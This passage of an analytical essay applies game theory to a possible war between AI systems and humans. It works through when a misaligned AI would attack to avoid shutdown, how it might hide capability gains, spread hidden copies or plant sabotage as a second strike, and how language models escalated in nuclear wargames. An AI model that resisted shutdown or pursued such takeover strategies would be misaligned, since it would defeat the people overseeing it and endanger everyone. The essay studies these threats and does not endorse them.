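The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the AI side grows stronger gradually, humans lose little by waiting another round, and the AI side can make up for that loss with a concession. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining may reliably prevent war when power shifts continuously. A sudden jump is more dangerous because even the largest concession the AI side could make beforehand may not make up for what humans would lose by waiting.

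Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI's power to grow, and two of them suggest it could grow suddenly. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, which suggests steady growth. But models have sometimes gone abruptly from failing at a task to succeeding at it, and AI that helps to improve AI could accelerate progress. Even if AI's abilities jump, though, its chance of winning a war might rise more slowly.

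An AI that expects humans to attack before it grows stronger may strike first, despite poor odds. It could also hide how fast it is improving. If the deception worked, a preventive attack would be less likely, but if humans suspected deception, they might attack an AI that was not improving at all.

#### Bargaining over power itself

Some possible deals would change the balance of power. Goldstein compares them to a dispute over the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Whoever held the heights would have a military advantage, so the two sides couldn't divide them and expect the division to last. With AI, the obvious examples are deals over an off switch and over whether the AI may improve itself. Accepting a working off switch would weaken the AI in every later dispute, while allowing it to improve itself, even within limits, would shift power somewhat in its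 favour.

Powell (2006) shows that these disputes, preventive wars and attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first all share the same mechanism. In each case, a side that makes peace now may be in a worse position later, and its opponent can't promise not to take advantage of that.

AI systems might be better than governments at making promises that others can check. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers how AI systems could bargain by committing to verifiable rules about which offers they would accept. An AI might commit to demanding everything if it could prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise to accepting no less than half. Such commitments could solve the problem in the two-round example. But they could also cause a war that better information would not have prevented, if two AI systems locked in demands that add up to more than there is to divide.

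That model covers only bargaining between AI systems. Humans might be unable to verify an AI's commitment, and an AI would have even less reason to trust a human promise, since a new government can reverse its predecessor's decision.

### Keeping a war limited

Even after fighting starts, both sides could agree to limit it, for example by sparing cities or power stations, as countries at war have sometimes done. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The AI side's payoff comes first in each cell.

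| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI side fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **AI side fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that holds back while its opponent escalates gets nothing, so each will escalate if it expects the other to. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual escalation. With Goldstein's payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

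Enemies who can't talk to each other can sometimes agree on limits. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they rely on focal points, which are choices that stand out to everyone. For example, people who try to name the same positive number without speaking tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline or a river can work the same way. So can the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, because each side can tell when the other has crossed it.

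Many of these lines protect something that both sides have. An army may spare enemy civilians partly so that the enemy will spare its own. Goldstein doubts this would work with AI, because any AI system might fight, so there may be no AI civilians. AI systems may also have no territory, and their data centres may be in human cities. A ban on biological weapons would protect only humans. If one side has nothing equivalent to lose, the other can't retaliate in kind, and it is hard to say what mutual restraint would mean.

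Goldstein may be too quick to conclude that nearly all the focal points are missing. Humans and AI systems both need electricity, for example, and both would notice an attack on the grid. An agreement to leave power stations alone would be easy to understand and protect something valuable to each. But cutting the power is one of the few ways humans can stop an AI, so they might refuse the limit that would otherwise make the most sense.

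The payoffs in the stag hunt fit the bargaining model if each side has an even chance of winning, a limited war destroys a fifth of everything, and a total war destroys four-fifths. If both sides knew beforehand that any war would become total, they would have a very wide range of possible deals, from 0.1 to 0.9. If they expected the war to stay limited, the range would be only 0.4 to 0.6, and moderate optimism on both sides could eliminate it. The lack of focal points is therefore most dangerous when nobody has noticed it, because each side may start a war it expects to stay limited and then be unable to stop it from growing.

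### Would attacking be the best move whatever the other side did?

Salib and Goldstein reach a gloomier conclusion with a simpler game, in which neither side can make offers. Each side either attacks, trying to disable the other permanently, or ignores the other and pursues its own goals. They call this the state of nature and base it on current law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. A company may delete or retrain its AI at any time, and the police and courts would side with the company.

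| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI side attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI side ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI side, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. Attacking is therefore better for the AI side whatever humans do, which makes it the dominant strategy, and the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

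Salib and Goldstein say that the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. They assume that an attacker can gain by taking resources the other side would have used, that attacks destroy some of those resources, and that mutual attacks destroy more than a one-sided attack. They also assume that attacking is better than being caught defending.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only because of that last assumption. Salib and Goldstein say at one point that mutual conflict produces the worst possible result for everyone involved. In their table, mutual war has the lowest combined payoff, but the worst outcome for either side is to be attacked while passive, which has a payoff of zero.

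Suppose mutual war really were the worst outcome for both sides. Swap two of the payoffs, so that mutual war pays nothing and a side that is passive when attacked gets 1,000:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI side attacks** | 0, 0 | 5,000, 1,000 |
| **AI side ignores** | 1,000, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is no longer dominant, because a side that expects an attack now does better by giving way. It is still the best reply to a passive opponent. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither side acts at random, the only stable outcomes are those in which one side attacks and the other gives way.

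Chicken can still end in mutual war. Neither side wants to be the one that gives way, and if each tries to keep the other guessing, they may both attack. The game above also has a stable outcome in which each side attacks with a probability of two-thirds, which leads to mutual war 44 percent of the time. But that probability falls sharply as war gets worse. If mutual war gave each side a payoff of −10,000 instead of 0, each would attack about 15 percent of the time, and mutual war would happen in only about 2 percent of cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, making mutual war worse has no effect until it becomes worse than being attacked while passive.

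A different game may be realistic for each side. If humans delete an AI, it achieves none of its goals, so it may prefer a war that gives it even a small chance of achieving them. Humans who didn't resist an AI might live on under its control, and many might prefer that to a war in which billions starved. If so, the AI side does best by attacking whatever humans do, and humans do best by giving in to an attack, which makes this the only stable outcome. The AI side would then win without fighting the war that could have ruined it. But if humans expected the AI to exterminate them after they surrendered, they would have every reason to resist.

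#### What a surprise attack is worth

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could also model the situation as chicken or a stag hunt. They prefer the prisoner's dilemma partly because it applies to many conflicts, including those between humans, and partly because it is the hardest of the three to solve. That difficulty is a good reason to test a remedy such as AI rights against it, but it isn't evidence that AI and humans will face a prisoner's dilemma.

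The bargaining model helps explain the dilemma in Salib and Goldstein's game. Peace is worth 6,000 in total and mutual war only 2,000. In the bargaining model, a loss that large would leave plenty of room for a deal. But either side can get 5,000 by surprising a passive opponent, and no division of 6,000 can give both sides that much. The dilemma therefore depends on surprise attacks being very likely to work and doing little damage.

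*Chapter 3 Bargaining (Week 3 & 4)*, a set of study notes, explains that Fearon expects a smaller advantage from striking first to narrow the bargaining range, the set of deals both sides prefer to war, without making attack the dominant strategy. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, and the AI side has a 60 percent chance of winning if it strikes first but 40 percent if humans do. Each side then insists on at least 0.48 of the total. That leaves a range only 0.04 wide, compared with 0.2 if neither side gained from striking first. If the first striker had a 70 percent chance, each side would insist on 0.56 and no deal would be possible.

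An AI's dependence on people would also reduce what it could gain from a surprise attack. If the AI side gained only 2,500 from attacking passive humans, because it would lose their labour, it would do better to leave peaceful humans alone. If humans depended on AI in the same way, the game would become a stag hunt, in which both peace and war are stable. With the other payoffs unchanged, each side would do better by staying peaceful only if it were more than two-thirds confident that the other would too.

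### More than one round and more than two players

In Salib and Goldstein's main game, both sides choose once, at the same moment. Real humans and AI systems would interact for years and could respond to each other's actions. In an appendix, Salib and Goldstein consider a game in which the sides can trade for three rounds, and either can end the game at any point by attacking. A side gets 10 for attacking an opponent who doesn't attack, and 4 for each round of honest trade. Three rounds of trade therefore yield 12, which makes peace a stable outcome. War remains stable too, since a side that expects an attack should still attack.

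This result holds only if an attack yields 10 in total, whatever the attacker has already gained. If an AI could instead keep the 8 it had gained in the first two rounds and add 10 by attacking in the third, it would finish with 18, more than it could get from trade. Humans would expect this and attack earlier, the AI would expect that too, and there would be no peace even in the first round. Peace would be easier to keep if there were no known last round, because there would always be future trade to lose. But an AI that expected that it would soon need nothing from humans would in effect face a last round.

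Another problem is that humanity doesn't act as one player. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on other people. Suppose that replacing an AI is worth $10 billion to its developer and has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, but if the company's share is under $10 billion, going ahead is profitable. Fearon set aside this explanation for war, in which the people who make the decision bear only part of the losses. Even a d high enough to deter humanity as a whole might not deter the company.

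A divided group of AI systems would have trouble starting a war, even if together they had a good chance of winning it. Goldstein borrows Schelling's example of a mob of twenty facing one man with six bullets. Together they could overpower him, but if they can't coordinate, nobody wants to be among the first six to charge. Individual AI systems might likewise wait for others to move first. Coordination would be much less of a problem for identical copies with one shared goal.

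## When an AI would fight despite ruinous costs

The bargaining model compares war with a settlement that both sides keep. But humans could still switch off an AI that lived in peace with them, and it might accept a very damaging war to escape that risk. In an unreviewed preprint, *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) works out how much damage such an AI should accept.

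### What escaping shutdown is worth

In Saklakov's model, the AI gets a reward of 1 for each period in which it keeps working on its goals. It cares slightly less about later rewards, so it multiplies them by a discount factor of 0.99 for each period it has to wait. While humans are in control, they switch the AI off with probability h in each period. This is the shutdown risk, which is 1 percent in his main example. (It is unrelated to the h that stood for humans' confidence of winning in the bargaining model.)

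If the AI complies, the next period's reward is worth 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 to it now, because it discounts the reward by 1 percent and has a 99 percent chance of still running. The reward after that is worth 0.9801², and so on. Complying is therefore worth

1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.25.

If the AI attacks instead, it gives up the current period's reward and suffers a one-off loss C, such as destroyed hardware. Nobody can switch it off afterwards, so its later rewards are worth 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99. Attacking is worth 99 − C, which is more than complying is worth if C is below about 48.75.

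This AI would sacrifice almost half the value of victory to remove a 1 percent risk. Victory would be Pyrrhic only if the AI lost more than that. With a loss of 60, for example, it would end up with 39 instead of 50.25. The same limit applies if the war permanently reduces the AI's reward instead of imposing a one-off loss. The AI would then fight if d, the share destroyed, was below about 49 percent.

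Whether the AI attacks depends on how patient it is. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent shutdown risk, it would accept losses of at most about 3.7 periods' worth of reward to take over. With a discount factor of 0.5, it wouldn't attack even if the risk were 50 percent and the war caused it no losses, because attacking would mean giving up a reward now for later ones that it heavily discounts.

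Saklakov argues that misaligned AI systems will almost always have an incentive to take over. He relies on a theorem by Turner and colleagues that, in many settings, the best strategy for most possible goals is to avoid being shut down. But an AI that wants to avoid shutdown won't necessarily accept unlimited losses to do so, as Saklakov's own limit on C shows.

### When the attack might fail

Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. If fighting doesn't itself lower the AI's payoff, attacking is worth 99p, and the AI prefers it to complying only if p is above about 51 percent. If fighting lowers the payoff by 20 whether or not the attack succeeds, that threshold rises to 71 percent.

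An AI with worse odds might comply only until they improve. Suppose its chance of winning is 40 percent now but will be 90 percent in 20 periods. Attacking now is worth 39.6, less than complying forever. But complying for 20 periods and then attacking is worth about 76, even allowing for the chance that humans switch it off first. Saklakov acknowledges that comparing only immediate attack with never attacking would not be enough if waiting improved the odds. If an AI expects to grow stronger, its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it has decided against war.

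### Winning and then breaking down

In Saklakov's model, a victorious AI can run forever, but a real one might have killed the people who maintained its machines. The following extension, which is not in his preprint, adds a breakdown risk b, the chance in each period that a victorious AI stops working.

If b is 2 percent, each period after the attack multiplies the value of the reward by 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. Victory is then worth

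0.9702 + 0.9702² + … ≈ 32.6.

That is well below the 50.25 the AI could expect from complying, so even a free and certain takeover would be a Pyrrhic victory. The two options are equally good when b is just under 1 percent. That is about the same as the shutdown risk because attacking replaces one risk of being stopped with another, but it is slightly lower because the AI also loses a period's reward while it attacks.

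This comparison assumes that the AI achieves no more per period after winning than it did before. If winning gave it many more resources, it might accept a higher breakdown risk. At b = 2 percent, winning would be worth more than complying if it raised the AI's reward per period by more than about 54 percent.

The AI might also repair the damage. Suppose b stays at 2 percent until the AI learns to maintain everything itself, then falls to zero. Attacking is worthwhile if the dangerous period lasts no more than 43 periods. An AI could therefore rationally choose a victory that left it badly weakened for a long time, if it expected to recover.

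The model doesn't specify how long a period is, which matters when applying it to real machines. A shutdown risk of 1 percent a month is about 11 percent a year, while 1 percent a day would make shutdown within a year almost certain. Anyone applying the model has to measure h and b over the same length of time.

### The last-chance attack

Saklakov keeps the shutdown risk fixed, but he notes that an AI would have more reason to attack if it expected humans to act soon. The table shows how much this expectation changes the chance of success above which an attack that costs nothing is better than complying, with the same discount factor as before.

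| Shutdown risk per period | Value of complying | Chance of success needed if nothing breaks down | Chance needed if b is 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% | Complying is always better |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% | Complying is always better |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% | 28% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2% | 6% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1% | 3% |

An AI that knew humans would switch it off after the current period would fight even with a 96 percent chance of losing and a 2 percent breakdown risk if it won. If winning instead left it with a 20 percent breakdown risk per period, and so an expected life of about five periods, it would still attack if its chance of winning was above 26 percent. Despite the damage to the AI, such a victory wouldn't be Pyrrhic, because peace offered even less.

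The threat of shutdown is a serious problem for any argument that AI systems will avoid war because they depend on humans. That dependence makes victory less valuable to an AI, but an imminent shutdown can reduce the value of peace much more. An AI could therefore choose to fight even if it understands how badly the war will go.

Companies regularly replace their models, but an AI facing replacement has nothing to lose by fighting only if the next system won't pursue its goals. The AI must also know that replacement is coming and have some way to attack. A moderately powerful AI with hidden copies might meet these conditions, but one that humans could easily switch off would not.

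Saklakov also models the human response, using a game in which humans either trust the AI or shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. He concludes that no stable peace is possible if both sides know the AI would lose nothing by fighting, because humans won't trust it, but that peace can be stable if the AI would lose something by fighting.

That second condition doesn't require an AI that shares human values. Saklakov represents an AI that does share them by making the cost of attacking so large that it never wants to attack. But a likely defeat or a high breakdown risk could also make fighting a bad choice for a misaligned AI, and Saklakov briefly acknowledges that strict controls might do this. Even then, peace would be only one possible outcome. If the AI came to expect a shutdown anyway, the bottom rows of the table would apply again.

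### Goals that make ruin acceptable

The calculations so far assume that the AI gets nothing of value once it stops running. This is reasonable for an AI that has to keep working to achieve its goals, but some goals could stay achieved after the AI stops. Suppose an AI wants to prevent humans from ever building another AI with different goals. If it killed everyone and then broke down, it would still have achieved its goal and lost nothing it valued.

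This AI has a long-term goal but doesn't have to survive to achieve it. Long-term goals are therefore not enough to support Heninger's argument, written for AI Impacts, that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone. The goals must also require the AI, or something like it, to keep working.

An AI with a short task might need to survive only briefly. Suppose victory would guarantee an AI 20 periods of operation, followed by certain collapse. The AI in Saklakov's main example would value this at only about 18, so it would comply. But suppose another AI wants only to finish a calculation that will take ten more periods. If it complies, it has about a 90 percent chance of finishing before humans switch it off. If it takes over, it is certain to finish, and what happens afterwards doesn't matter to it.

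That AI would attack only if it had more than a 90 percent chance of winning, because its short horizon removes most of the reason for war along with the fear of ruin. But if the risk of shutdown is 10 percent per period, the required chance falls to about 35 percent. Humans who tried to interrupt such a task could therefore make an attack much more attractive.

#### Copies and successors

An AI might care about its goals without caring which system achieves them. It could then accept its own destruction if it expected a copy to keep pursuing those goals. In the example with a 2 percent breakdown risk, suppose a copy would take over as soon as the original failed. Attacking would then be better than complying if the copy could achieve more than about 27 percent as much per period as the original.

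But this assumes that no copy would keep running if humans shut down the original in peacetime. If copies would survive a peacetime shutdown as well as they would survive a war, the AI has less to gain from preventing the shutdown, and complying is again the better choice. Confidence in copies favours war only if the AI thinks they are more likely to survive in a ruined world than to escape a human search. It is not obvious that they are, since a copy hidden on an ordinary computer would have electricity after a peaceful shutdown but might not after a war.

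The prospect of a successor could also reduce an AI's incentive to fight. An AI could lose very little by letting humans replace it if it expected the next model to share its goals, but it would have much more reason to resist if it expected humans to correct those goals. It might find it hard to predict whether its goals would survive the replacement.

#### Very ambitious goals

Some goals could make almost any risk worthwhile. Suppose an AI wants to use as many resources as possible, and victory would let it achieve a thousand times as much per period as it does under human control. If there were no breakdowns, victory would be worth 99,000, so a costless attack would be better than complying even if its chance of success was about one in 2,000. If there were a 50 percent chance of a breakdown in every period, victory would still be worth about 980, nearly twenty times as much as complying.

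An AI like this could fight knowing that it would probably be destroyed, and by its own standards it might be right to do so. Humans would find it hard to deter, because cutting its chance of winning from 10 percent to 1 percent would barely affect its decision.

### Goals that favour restraint

Such extreme gambles appeal to an AI only if it values a small chance of an enormous reward at its average payoff. The AI may instead be risk-averse, preferring a guaranteed outcome to a gamble with the same or even a somewhat higher average payoff. Suppose peace guarantees it a payoff of 50, while war offers a 60 percent chance of 99 and a 40 percent chance of nothing. War has an average payoff of 59.4. But if the AI values each payoff at its square root, peace scores 7.1 and war scores 6.0, so it chooses peace. It would need more than a 71 percent chance of winning to prefer war.

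Risk aversion discourages an AI from fighting only if peace is reasonably safe. If humans may switch the AI off at any time, complying is also risky, and a cautious AI might fight to remove the uncertainty. The incentive for a last-chance attack is strongest when shutdown is certain and imminent, but risk aversion helps least then because the AI has no attractive safe option.

An AI whose goals take few resources to satisfy would also have less to gain from winning. If it needed 1 percent of the world's computing power and had no use for more, it would get nothing from conquering the other 99 percent, though it could still want to protect its 1 percent. The AI in Saklakov's model is already like this, since it gets the same reward per period before and after the takeover and fights only for security.

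Modest goals matter more when victory is likely to be ruinous. At b = 2 percent, an AI has to gain at least 54 percent more per period to make up for the risk of breaking down. An ambitious AI might expect to gain that much, but one that already had everything it could use would not. The satisfied AI would do better to keep complying, unless the shutdown risk rose to about the breakdown risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a limited goal can lead an AI to seek unlimited resources. An AI that wanted to make a million paperclips could never be certain it had counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to check. This is a good reason not to assume that a limited goal is safe. But the extra certainty would be worth very little to the AI, so even a small risk of ruin should deter it from fighting. The argument therefore applies much more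 strongly to an AI that can take resources without risk than to one that would have to win a destructive war.

### How language models weigh victory against cost

Nobody can say which of these goals a future AI would have, but researchers have asked language models to make decisions about war for imaginary states. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested what makes a model more willing to invade. Chupilkin wrote five scenarios based on modern conflicts, such as a preemptive war and an attack on a breakaway island. In each scenario, he set seven factors to either low or high, which gave 640 descriptions in total.

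Chupilkin gave each description to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 times. Each time, the model returned a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The average score was about 35, and roughly a fifth of the scores were above 50.

| Factor | Low setting | High setting | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public support at home | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
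| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
| Deaths among invading troops | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less | 5% of GDP or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |

Chupilkin describes the effects of the costs as about half as large as those of public support and likely victory, but in his averages each cost has only about a fifth to two-fifths as much effect. The costs still mattered when war looked promising. Together, the four costs reduced the score by about 42 points when victory was likely, compared with 16 when it was unlikely. This may be partly because scores were already low when victory was unlikely, so they had less room to fall.

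The comparison also depends on the settings Chupilkin chose. Raising the chance of victory from 30 to 70 percent is a much bigger change than raising economic losses from 2 to 5 percent of GDP. A model could sensibly give more weight to the chance of victory and still refuse a war that would destroy half the economy. None of the losses tested is close to ruinous, so the study can't show whether the model would accept a Pyrrhic victory.

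Chupilkin tried one of the scenarios on four other models and found the results remarkably consistent, though average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was also less willing to invade when victory was more likely, which Chupilkin thinks may mean it struggled with the scenario. A closing window of opportunity raised Claude's score by 19 points but made little difference to most of the others.

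#### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave newer models much more destructive options. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, both leaders announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the one they had announced. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

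At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, the crisis escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attacks, which are aimed at cities. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, its opponent reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time.

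Full-scale nuclear war happened in only three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which random accidents built into the simulation then escalated. The models readily used smaller nuclear weapons but mostly stopped short of total war, so the 95 percent figure doesn't mean that they nearly always chose mutual destruction.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when it faced a deadline. It lost every game that had no deadline, and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of those games. In games with a deadline, it always used tactical nuclear weapons and won three-quarters of the time. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

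This resembles a last-chance attack. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 could lose ground and keep playing, but at a deadline restraint meant certain defeat. Payne suggests that training made the model reluctant to escalate but didn't rule escalation out, though he says he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. He also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different crises from those without, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

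### Why this is weak evidence about an AI's own choices

Payne's game does little to penalize a ruinous victory. A side wins by gaining enough territory, or in some games by holding more of it when time runs out, and the side that escalates further gains territory. Nuclear fighting weakens both armies, but a leader whose country lies in ruins can still win. A model that escalates may therefore just be playing the game well.

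The instructions also push the models towards war. In one scenario, the side that strikes first will probably survive, while hesitation means total destruction. In another, defeat would end the nation's independence, and the leader must consider all options. Payne based the two leaders on the early Cold War and described one as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk.

Whether an AI goes to war can depend on its instructions. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version a few times and say they can't tell whether the aims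 or some other part of the setup explains the difference from Payne's results.

If the aims do explain it, these experiments mostly show how a model pursues a goal someone gave it. The important question for a war between AI and humanity is what goals the AI would have without such instructions.

Models' answers also depend on how researchers pose the question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear attack, but all nine tested models choose a move when the same decision is part of a board game. The opponent in that game has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate, so launching carries no risk of mutual ruin. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis scenario, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions. If the models had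 a stable preference for victory over survival, such changes should not affect what they choose.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use language-model wargames to guide policy without a safety case that others can check. One of his concerns is that a model may decide both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. This is less of a problem in Payne's study, where fixed rules determine the results. Matlin does think wargames can expose failures in AI systems that influence decisions. GPT-5.2's sudden change near a deadline is an example of a failure that a short or open-ended test could miss.

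The models also have nothing at stake. If a simulated country loses its cities, the model playing its leader keeps running, and if the country wins, the model gains no resources or protection from shutdown. In Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, nuclear policy researcher Tong Zhao suggests that AI models may not understand stakes as humans do. A model might sacrifice an imaginary population but not its own future. It might also protect that population because its training rewards caution, yet still fight when its own goals are at risk.

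A more relevant experiment would place an AI in a contained simulation and give it a goal of its own that depends on machines other players maintain. The AI would then choose between shutdown and a takeover that would damage those machines. Researchers could vary h and b separately and see whether the AI attacked less often as victory became more ruinous. The result would still come from a simulation, and an AI that recognised the test might behave differently outside it.

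## How far mutually assured destruction carries over

For decades the United States and the Soviet Union could have destroyed each other, and neither attacked. In 1953 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer compared them to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life, as the columnist Andreas Kluth recalls in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (2026). If AI and humanity could each ruin the other, the same risk might deter both from attacking.

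Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence has stringent requirements, and that two countries don't meet them just by owning nuclear weapons.

### How nuclear deterrence works

In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that the most important fact about nuclear weapons was that neither side could escape the destruction. He distinguishes two ways of winning a war. A country may end the war better off than it started, or only better off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid fighting. Britain and France won the Second World War in the weaker sense, because the war did them great harm but defeat by the Nazis would have done more. Jervis thinks nobody could win an all-out nuclear war in either sense. A victory that fails even the weaker test is Pyrrhic, so under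 mutually assured destruction both sides expect any victory to be Pyrrhic.

American officials sometimes used another standard, comparing how well each side would fare. In 1968 Harold Brown, then Secretary of the Air Force, warned that the Soviets might not be deterred if they expected to recover several times faster than the United States. Jervis objects that each side should instead compare its own losses with what it was fighting for. An AI could make the same mistake by comparing its losses with humanity's.

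For the standoff to hold, each side needs:

- weapons that would survive a surprise attack, so that it can deliver a second strike
- a fair idea of what the other side has
- a way to tell who attacked it
- an opponent whose leaders care about what the second strike would destroy

The opponent must also believe the threat, which is difficult when carrying it out would be suicidal.

*MAD with aliens* (Korhonen, 2013) describes how attractive a first strike looked before the Soviet Union had weapons that could survive one. In 1954 a study group working for the American military chiefs proposed deliberately starting a war before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States itself. Larger arsenals and nearly invulnerable submarines later made such plans look hopeless.

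A formula from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, helps to explain why submarines made such a difference. An attacker spends I on a first strike. With probability π it disarms its opponent and wins a prize worth V, and otherwise it suffers retaliation that costs it D. If waiting would leave it no better or worse off, attacking pays only when πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, which means that the prize has to be worth more than

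(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Here π is the chance of disarming the opponent and D is the attacker's own loss. These differ from p, the chance of winning the war, and d, the share destroyed. The table sets I to zero.

| Chance of disarming the opponent | Prize needed if retaliation costs 100 | Prize needed if retaliation costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 1,800 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 90% | 11 | 22 |
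| 99% | 1 | 2 |

Doubling the damage from retaliation only doubles the prize an attacker needs to justify striking first. Cutting the attacker's chance of a disarming strike from 90 to 50 percent makes the necessary prize nine times as large. A small force that will almost certainly survive can therefore deter better than a large one that might not. For example, if retaliation would do only 20 units of damage but the attacker had just a 10 percent chance of preventing it, the prize would have to be worth 180 units.

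A country whose weapons are vulnerable also has a reason to use them first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examines whether this could lead two rational players into war, because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. As an illustration (the numbers are not Schelling's), suppose each side has a 10 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and fear adds half the probability it assigns to being attacked. Each side's chance of attacking then settles at 20 percent. If fear adds four-fifths of that probability instead, the chance settles at 50 percent, and if it adds nine-tenths, war is certain. A secure second strike reduces the fear on both sides, because a country that can retaliate after an attack has less reason to strike first.

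### Striking first at an AI

If every copy of an AI runs on machines that humans control, humans can disarm it completely by switching it off, and they lose only its services. In Tan's formula, π is then close to 1, so almost any benefit justifies a first strike. An AI that wants to keep running is as vulnerable as a country whose bombers are all parked on one runway, even if the company shutting it down is only retiring an old model and doesn't think of that as an attack. If the AI has any means of attack, it must use them before humans switch it off.

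Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this could give both sides a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

Hidden copies could serve the AI as submarines served the superpowers. Rendall and his co-authors expect a superintelligent system to spread copies of itself through the internet quite easily. It might also break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that had little to lose. A copy on a government's own servers would be especially hard to attack, since humans elsewhere would have to risk war with that country to reach it.

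Hidden copies of an AI are only partly comparable to missile submarines. A submarine carries its own reactor, crew and weapons, and a single one can destroy many cities. A hidden copy needs working chips, and one small enough to escape notice may be too weak to retaliate. The AI could prepare its retaliation in advance, perhaps with sabotage that would begin unless one of its copies kept sending a signal. That would give it a second strike, but humans might discover the sabotage, or a network fault might set it off.

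Korhonen offers a way to estimate how sure an attacker would have to be. He was asking whether an alien civilisation would destroy humanity as a precaution, and he assumed that two very different civilisations might be unable to verify each other's intentions. To escape punishment, the attacker has to find every essential target, hit them all hard enough, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no third party able and willing to strike the attacker. The chance of being attacked in return is

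1 − (chance of finding × chance of hitting × chance of destroying × chance of no third party).

An attacker that is 95 percent sure of each condition still faces an 18.5 percent chance of a counterattack. At 90 percent the chance is 34 percent. To get it below 1 percent, the attacker would have to be about 99.75 percent sure of each.

Finding the copies looks like the hardest step for humans attacking an AI with hidden copies. If humans were 95 percent sure of each of the other three conditions but only 50 percent sure they had found everything, the risk of retaliation would be 57 percent. The third party might be a government hosting a copy, or another AI system that expected to be attacked next.

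Like other estimates that multiply steps, Korhonen's formula treats the steps as independent. If all four conditions depended on whether the attacker's intelligence was good, and the attacker was 95 percent sure it was, the risk would be only 5 percent. The formula also assumes that a victim who could still retaliate would do so. Korhonen accepts that survivors might prefer not to draw attention to themselves, and a lone copy of an AI might well make that choice.

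But a surviving AI could copy itself as quickly as it could find hardware, so an incomplete attack might gain humans very little time. Humans would recover much more slowly. Korhonen says that five thousand survivors could repopulate the Earth in a little over 700 years at 1 percent annual growth, though at that rate it would take about 1,400.

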